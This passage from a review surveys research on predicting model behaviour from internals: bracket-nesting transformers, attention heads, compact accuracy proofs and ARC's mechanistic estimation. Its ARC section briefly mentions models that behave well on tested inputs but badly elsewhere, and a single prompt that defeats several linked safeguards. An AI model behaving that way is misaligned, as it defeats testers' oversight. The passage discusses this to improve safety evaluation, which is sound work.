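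There are five general kinds of alteration: rephrasing, renaming, moving the problem to a different subject, adding irrelevant information and adding typos. Two other kinds need an expert, who either exploits unstated assumptions in the problem or makes it impossible to solve. In preliminary tests, rephrasing one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and making another problem unsolvable lowered a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy from 100% to 10%.

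One track includes the largest models, and another is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Submissions run on the organizers' computers without internet access. They may use weights and activations, but also output probabilities and other external statistics, so an entry could win without tracing the model's internal steps.

On one model with 8 billion parameters, the organizers' first baseline, a probe on the last token of the problem, was right in 58.4% of cases (±7.5), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasons reached 69.2% (±10.1), though the margins overlap.

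Even the 58% may be too high. The organizers reported accuracy for the best-performing layer, and with dozens of layers, one will usually look good by luck. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a report by a competing team, gives an average accuracy of 50.1% across layers. When the team chose the layer using separate data, the probe's accuracy was 55.2%.

The final leaderboard was scheduled for 1 December 2026 and the workshop for later that month. As of 5 December, no final test results appear to be public. The team's own scores come from the much smaller validation sets, where it was right on 10 of 14 cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Giving the same answer every time for each model was right on 9 cases in the small-model track and 12 in the main track.

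Ishraq and colleagues trained probes to predict from a problem's text how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about it. They used the predicted length as a measure of difficulty and predicted that models would be robust on the easier problems, without looking for a mechanism. These predictions were right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based only on the length of the problem. But the researchers had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier should mean more robust. On MATH, an older collection of competition problems, the relationship reversed, and the AUC-ROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Directly testing whether a model gave the same answer to reworded problems used about 28,000 tokens per problem and was no better than guessing (0.46).

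The way the organizers label the cases helps explain these results. Let $a_0$ be a model's accuracy on the original problem and $a_\phi$ its accuracy after an alteration of type $\phi$. The label depends on the largest drop,

$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi).$$

According to Ishraq and colleagues, an answer counts as robust if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if it is at least 0.25, and the organizers leave out cases in between. If a model always solves the original question, but solves it 95% of the time after rephrasing and only 70% after renaming, its answer counts as spurious because a large drop under one kind of change is enough.

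In the labelled data, there are 20 pairs of labels from two of the four small models on the same problem, and the labels agree in all 20. If this holds in the final test, a forecaster could do well by judging the problem and ignoring the model, which is not what the competition's organizers set out to measure.

Adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem decided the label more often than any other alteration. It did so in 43% of cases across eight systems, though this estimate rests on only seven problems. In a separate test with public problems, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the small models, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and it gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. To predict such failures from a model's internal steps, researchers would need to trace how it checks its premises, if it does so at all. The organizers' templates omit this check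 because they list only the calculations that lead to the answer.

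## Predicting which rule a model will follow from its attention patterns

In the olympiad challenge, a forecaster might do well by judging the problem and ignoring the model. That can't work when every model passes the ordinary test and the models differ only on new inputs. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers on a task that two different rules could solve, then tried to predict from each model's attention which rule it would follow. The study, revised in 2026, extends the workshop paper *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024).

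### Two rules that agree on the training data

Each model reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers True or False. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$, the depth at that position is

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j).$$

The counting rule gives True if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, which means that the depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, as in a correctly written formula. In "))((", the depth goes −1, −2, −1, 0. The counting rule gives True because there are two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule gives False because the depth is negative at the first three positions. Li and colleagues call such positions violations.

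The table applies both rules to four strings, along with a shortcut that some models turned out to use.

| String | Depth at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule | "Starts with an opening bracket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | True |
|)((( | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | False | False | True |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | False |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True |

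The training data contained only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get a perfect score by learning either rule. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like the last two, which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. A model's nesting score is the share of these strings it labels False, so a model that always follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that always follows the counting rule scores 0%.

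The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 models got at least 99% of ordinary strings right.

The models differed widely on the new strings, which no test on ordinary strings could have revealed. The nesting score was exactly 0% for 66 models, 61 of which had a single layer. It was at least 90% for 28 models, all with two or three layers, but only three models labelled every string False. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

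### A shortcut that appears only on new strings

Li and colleagues found that eighteen of the one-layer models labelled a string True if it began with an opening bracket and False otherwise. These models had a nesting score of about 55%, close to what guessing would produce, but they gave nearly identical answers to one another.

The 55% follows from how the researchers made the test strings. If you shuffle ten opening and ten closing brackets, half of the results begin with a closing bracket. One in 11 is correctly nested, and all of those begin with an opening bracket. Of the strings that are not correctly nested, 0.5 / (10/11) = 55% therefore begin with a closing bracket, and the shortcut labels these False.

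The models can't be relying on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it would mislabel half of those that should be False. They must have another method that works on ordinary strings but doesn't determine the answer on the new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models later learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

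Two observations support this explanation. First, the shortcut survived only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that no longer help. It survived in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained this way. Second, many other one-layer models seemed to use the shortcut for a time before settling on the counting rule. However, the researchers inferred the leftover circuit from the models' behaviour and did not locate it in the weights.

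A leftover like this could make an otherwise sound prediction fail. Suppose someone traced how one of these 18 models handles ordinary strings and found a circuit that counts brackets. They would expect the model to label all the new strings True, and would be wrong about 55% of the time.

### Heads that track nesting

A model that only counts brackets doesn't have to compute the depth at each position, so Li and colleagues expected models whose attention depends on depth to follow the nesting rule. They could check whether attention depends on depth using only ordinary strings.

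The model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured how strongly each head attends from that marker to each bracket. A head tracks depth on a string if a single threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, regardless of which gets more. They called it a hierarchical head if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Among ordinary strings, all such strings should be labelled False, since a correctly nested string has no violations.

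Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise does the reverse. In "())(((", the only violation is the third bracket. A violation-detecting head attends to it most and a sign-matching head attends to it least, because the string ends at a depth of 2. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

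No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This may explain why one-layer models never learned the nesting rule.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a nesting score above 50%. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had a hierarchical head, so the absence of such a head is much weaker evidence than its presence. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer can check nesting even if its attention is spread evenly.

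The 96% is less impressive because some training settings were enough on their own to predict the nesting rule. For example, all 30 of the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned it. Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with two other predictors on held-out models. One used general statistics about attention, such as the largest attention weight, and ignored bracket depth. The other used only the model's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

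| Predictor | Models set aside at random | Models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster has already seen how similar models behave, the training settings predict the rule best, so there is no need to look inside the network. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, the settings are barely better than guessing, but attention patterns still help.

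The second column is also the fairer test of the heads. The random selection includes one-layer models, which never have hierarchical heads and never follow the nesting rule, so they are easy to classify. The second column excludes them because it can only use combinations in which some models follow the nesting rule and others don't.

The general statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so interpreting the heads in terms of nesting did not make the forecast more accurate. The interpretation's one practical advantage was that someone could guess from the meaning of a hierarchical head which rule it indicates, whereas the researchers had to train the statistical predictor on models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew.

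Some heads behaved differently on the new strings. About 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on ordinary strings no longer met that definition, and 25% of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting. A description of a single head could therefore be wrong on the new strings even when the prediction about the whole model was right.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

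The models were trained to turn statements such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into questions such as "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question here, because the first auxiliary, "does", is also the main clause's auxiliary. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does". Moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

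The researchers searched the first three layers of the 79 models for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. A head counted if it put more than 20% of its attention on that word in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 models. Of those 59, 76% usually followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that usually followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

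By these percentages, 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting each model's rule from whether it has the head would be right for 57 of the 79 models (72%), only slightly better than the 53 (67%) from predicting the main-clause rule for every model. The AUC-ROC was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.72 for general attention statistics.

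The result may be weaker partly because the head's role is ambiguous on ordinary sentences. The main auxiliary always comes first in those sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test as one that attends to the main auxiliary. The bracket heads are more informative because strings such as "())(((" show directly whether attention follows depth.

### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

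Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models use their hierarchical heads by flattening the attention in every head, so that each token attended equally to every token available to it. This removes any extra attention to violations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

In models with heads that detect violations on the new strings, flattening attention lowered the nesting score, as one would expect if these heads help to apply the rule. In models with heads that match signs on the new strings, it raised the score. Models with sign-matching heads are more likely than others to follow the nesting rule, but their attention makes them follow it less consistently. Replacing each head's attention with its average produced the same pattern, and changing one head at a time produced a weaker version.

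The string "))((" suggests how this could happen. It ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends most to the last bracket and less to the three violations that show the string is badly nested. Flattening restores some of the attention to those violations.

Li and colleagues don't know why these heads develop. They could be a side effect of learning to nest, or they could help on ordinary strings and malfunction on new ones. They are more common in models trained with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-bracket shortcut.

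The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which is all the forecast uses, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads change type. So the conflict between prediction and causation is real, but it is less clear for the heads a forecaster would rely on.

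The conflict did not appear in the English models either. Ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The heads predicted to some extent which rule a model would follow, but these tests gave no sign that the models depended on the heads or that the heads interfered.

### Why testing on ordinary data can mislead

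In the bracket models, flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between its effects on ordinary and new strings was just 0.24. These attention patterns strongly affect the answers to new strings, but an experimenter who used only ordinary strings might have missed this.

Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. There may also be a simpler reason. A model with evenly spread attention can still compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, which is enough to label every ordinary string correctly, but the new strings require a further check.

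Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when it is close to 100%, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends using a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and comparing the results with ablations of random heads on data not used to choose the heads. It also warns that a natural way to code the ablation removes a mixture of several heads instead of the intended one.

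### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even when the explanation is not causally faithful. They distinguish finding features that let us control a model from finding structures that let us simulate it, and argue that either can demonstrate understanding. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that a theory can be judged by how useful it is for prediction, whether or not everything in it is real.

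Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations language models give for their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The sign-matching pattern meets that standard, but not the stricter one of describing the computation that produces the nested answers.

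The difference matters when someone wants to change a model. An engineer who noticed that nesting models have sign-matching heads might strengthen those heads to make a model nest more reliably, but this could make it worse. The correlation would be enough for choosing which of several finished models to use.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that attention-based methods currently meet none of these standards. The bracket experiments are a counterexample to the claim about prediction, at least for small models on an artificial task. Lee and colleagues also explain why a successful prediction may not identify the cause. If every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, a neuron that appears to respond to doctors may instead respond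 to men, and both readings make the same predictions until an input mentions a female doctor.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to a more general form of the pragmatic view. They argue that success on a test supports broader conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. Without knowing why a predictor works, we don't know which changes will break it. This is a serious objection to relying on hierarchical heads outside Li and colleagues' experiments. Causal features are not automatically a safe alternative, since the subspaces that controlled a model's verdicts on computer programs sometimes predicted correctness no better than random subspaces.

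A predictor of how well an image classifier will handle new inputs can work for one kind of change and not another. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare their approach to measuring cholesterol, which helped doctors predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology. Their measurements include the number of directions in which a network's internal representations of one class of object vary. For public models with two available sets of weights, these measurements correctly predicted which set would work better on new classes of images in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with the higher original accuracy was right only 37% of the time. When the classes stayed the same and the images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, original accuracy was the best predictor.

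Causal structure may help in such cases. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured whether an image classifier uses similar circuits for the same class across different styles of picture, and different circuits for different classes. Their score is the average circuit similarity within classes minus the average between classes. Across 48 models, its rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of activation similarity. They prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they support mainly with the same kind of experiment.

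All these studies compare many models, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model to learn which attention patterns go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models may vary less between training runs and depend less on individual heads. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the situation with large commercial models, in which AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

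## Estimating a network's accuracy from its weights

Li and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to find out which attention patterns went with which rule. A forecaster with only one model could try to deduce from its weights how often it will be right over a whole set of inputs, without running it on a sample of them. The set need not resemble the training data, as long as someone can specify it exactly.

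### Proving a minimum accuracy

The most demanding form of this deduction is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers from different random starting points to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLPs. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

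Checking every list proves the network's accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists to check by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the calculated value can never exceed the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the length of its calculation.

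The shorter proofs rely on the mechanism, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 5, 12, 37, 40, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37. In the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

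With this knowledge, the proof can check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assume the least favourable order, and infer the results for all other lists. Even shorter proofs bound many lists at once or replace the attention weights with a simpler approximation. One component of these weights is about 620 times as large as the next, so the approximation keeps that component and treats everything else as error.

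| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound many of these lists at once | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 28.4% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding tended to give a better guarantee. Researchers can therefore use the guarantee to test an explanation of the network as well as to forecast its accuracy.

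The last three rows are much weaker, although the models have not changed. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof has to assume that the unexplained part takes the worst possible value. Suppose a calculation leaves a hundred small errors, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10. A right answer that leads by 5 would almost certainly still win, but the proof cannot count it as correct.

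In a deeper network, each layer can also enlarge the errors from the one before. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs. For a language model, the accuracy that such a proof guarantees could easily fall to zero, even if the model were very accurate and researchers understood most of what it does.

### Giving up the guarantee

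A hundred errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction unless something in the network causes it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organization, therefore looks for a best estimate of the network's accuracy instead of a guaranteed minimum. It may assume that two quantities are unrelated if nobody has found a connection between them, and revise the estimate if someone later finds one.

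The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which make about a million combinations. Suppose that a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but someone runs the network on a hundred combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It would still count the other combinations as 0 on average, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the hundred that were tested.

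If the network always outputs 1, there should be a structural reason, and a good explanation would include it. This matters because a model might behave well on every input a tester tries and badly elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its 2026 account of the programme, gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

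Sampling is a hard baseline to beat because random inputs are usually representative. The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is the part of the input that varies and $c$ is a context that stays fixed during one estimate. The estimator $G$ receives the weights, the context and an explanation $\pi$, which may be about as long as the weights but not much longer. In roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, its error should satisfy

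$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled runs. For example, if the output is 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and the model is right 95% of the time, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, or 10,000 runs, the average squared error is 0.00000475, so sampling is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

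The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could contain just the network's average output, and the estimator could return that. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each one.

The Center also hoped that a mechanistic estimate could always beat sampling. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the number of runs grows, and the sum of this series grows without limit. Under the stronger conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum finite, which would make it slightly faster than sampling. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this conjecture is true for several problems, including the fraction of solutions to a random logic formula, but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample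 and the disproof. The original principle, which requires a mechanistic estimate only to match sampling, is still open.

### A network with ten parameters

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough that one might expect to understand them completely. It includes transformers, but the three that the Center's researchers describe in detail are recurrent networks. These read a list one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. If $h_t$ holds the hidden values after $t$ numbers, each step computes

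$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A final matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

The smallest of the three networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The researchers built a perfect version by hand. After it reads both numbers, its first neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ and its second holds $x_0 - x_1$, with any negative value replaced by 0. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

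The trained network does nearly the same thing. To find out how nearly, the researchers considered the difference between its two scores, which is negative when it picks the first position. Each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, so the difference follows a simple formula in each of six regions:

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive but vary from region to region. On a graph of $x_1$ against $x_0$, the regions are wedges that meet at the origin. The right answer changes at the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

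In four of the regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients ensure that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the diagonal. There, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly from the diagonal. The network is wrong only between this line and the diagonal.

The inputs come from a normal distribution in which every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that lies between the lines. A slope of 1 + 1/2,048 instead of 1 tilts a line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. This gap appears on both sides of the origin, so the total is 1/2,048 of a radian. Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens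 of thousands of runs.

The same reasoning works for untested inputs. Suppose every pair contained two positive numbers within about 3.5% of each other, which places it within one degree of the diagonal, and all angles in this range were equally likely. The network would then be wrong on about one in 140 pairs. A test score from the original distribution would not show this error rate.

### Counting surprise

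An explanation could produce an accurate estimate merely by listing many facts about the network. To rule this out, the Center uses surprise accounting. Each check in an explanation that could have turned out otherwise adds to the total surprise, which is measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total also includes whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation.

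For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits:

| What the explanation checks | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |

The Center considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights. Training probably had to make the coefficients in the last row nearly equal, because the accuracy depends on it. Forty bits is therefore plausible, although nobody has measured the amount of selection directly.

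Checking every region would not count as understanding in a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. The calculation would also take far longer than sampling.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The second network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers again analysed its regions, but used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region separately. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

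The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for neurons whose function they could recognize. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. If the list so far is 2, 5, 3, 7, the first holds about 5 and the second about 2. Other neurons help compute the maximum with one particular number excluded. This is useful because excluding a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

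This would ordinarily count as a good mechanistic explanation. The researchers used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 hidden neurons. But they could describe only five of the trained network's 16 neurons this way. Most of the others have many strong connections, and small errors in the descriptions matter more for more complicated neurons. The explanation therefore doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, which can be measured to within a fraction of a point by running the network a few thousand times.

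The Alignment Research Center has posed this as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate were as good as sampling. Language models can easily do this network's task, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to understand this network first.

### Wide networks with random weights

The Center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a random MLP to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through it.

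The average output of a neuron in the first layer is easy to calculate. Suppose a neuron multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4 and adds the results. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, so the average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.0.

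The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal, and they are related to one another because they all depend on the same original inputs. Wu and colleagues keep track of both problems with cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method works through the network in order:

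1. At each matrix of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
2. At each activation function, such as ReLU, it approximates the function with a series of polynomials and calculates how the function changes the cumulants.
3. At the output, it returns the first cumulant, which is the estimated average.

The number of cumulants grows quickly, so the method keeps only those up to some order $K$. This works in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many weakly related values, so the sum is close to normal and its higher cumulants are small. At a fixed depth, the squared error falls roughly as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width. If $K$ is 3, doubling a large width makes the squared error about eight times smaller.

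Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the depth is fixed, the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version, which used fourth-order cumulants, was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimized the software.

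A 2026 contest tested the method's weakness on deep networks. Entrants received the weights of random networks and could use any method to estimate their average outputs within a fixed compute budget. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed in October, to give cumulant-based methods a better chance.

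jamesrahenry, in *Predicting a network without running*, an entrant's account of the first phase, describes how one team measured the limits of the standard formulas. They replaced every approximation with the true value, and the result would still have come only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, sampling overtook the formulas at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide. The exact crossover must depend on the budget and the version of the method, since Wu and colleagues saw one version lose at eight layers.

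### Why training makes it harder

The higher cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution, can be dropped for random weights because nothing tends to make any of them large. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher cumulants can become important in a trained network, and that an estimate that ignores them can be badly wrong. The method would then need information about which ones to track.

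The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice each time training changes the weights. Nobody has such an algorithm yet. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are only reliable for random weights.

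The finished weights alone may not be enough to estimate a network's accuracy. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing them would not help. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to follow all of training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The Center acknowledges that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

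*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an algorithm with a limited budget has to select which parts of a network's behaviour to explain, and that nobody knows how to make it select well. The Center replied in 2026 that the newer plan, which uses a family of estimators with different budgets, no longer seems to need a solution. An estimate for a trained network, such as the one with 432 parameters, would be more convincing than either argument.

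Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, points out in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can work out that rate from how the model operates. Christiano is fairly confident that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is about as easy as training the model at less than 50%, and the Center's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

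### Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs

Although this work is unlikely to succeed, it may be worth pursuing because it could reveal failures that testing would miss. The Alignment Research Center describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

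The calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a single unusual prompt could trigger all three, the true probability might be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A safety test needs to find any mechanism that links several safeguards, so assuming independence is most dangerous where the estimate matters most. The Center answers that any such link is a piece of structure that a good enough explanation would include.

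Wu and colleagues have shown that the approach can work for random networks. They changed the end of a network with four hidden layers so that its average output was the probability of a neuron exceeding a high threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, their estimates were typically within 30% of the true value and took about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, which would usually contain no cases. In an earlier project on small transformers, which Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), methods that use a network's internals also beat simple sampling at estimating rare outputs.

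With an estimator that worked on trained models, a forecaster could also predict accuracy on new kinds of input by specifying a different distribution and repeating the calculation, as with the pairs of nearly equal numbers. But real inputs, such as what people will type into a chatbot next year, are much harder to specify than normally distributed numbers, and the Center accepts that someone has to learn their distribution from examples. It considers this safe because the inputs, unlike the trained model, have not been shaped to look good to people. The estimate would still be wrong if the learned distribution did not match next year's prompts.

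The forecaster also might not learn why the model fails. The Center expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, since its purpose is to let an algorithm calculate an estimate. The forecaster might learn that a model gives dangerous advice on one in ten million medical questions, but not what distinguishes those questions from the rest. Requesting separate estimates for different drugs or kinds of patient could help, but the forecaster would have to think of the right categories.

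## Language models trained to report another model's activations

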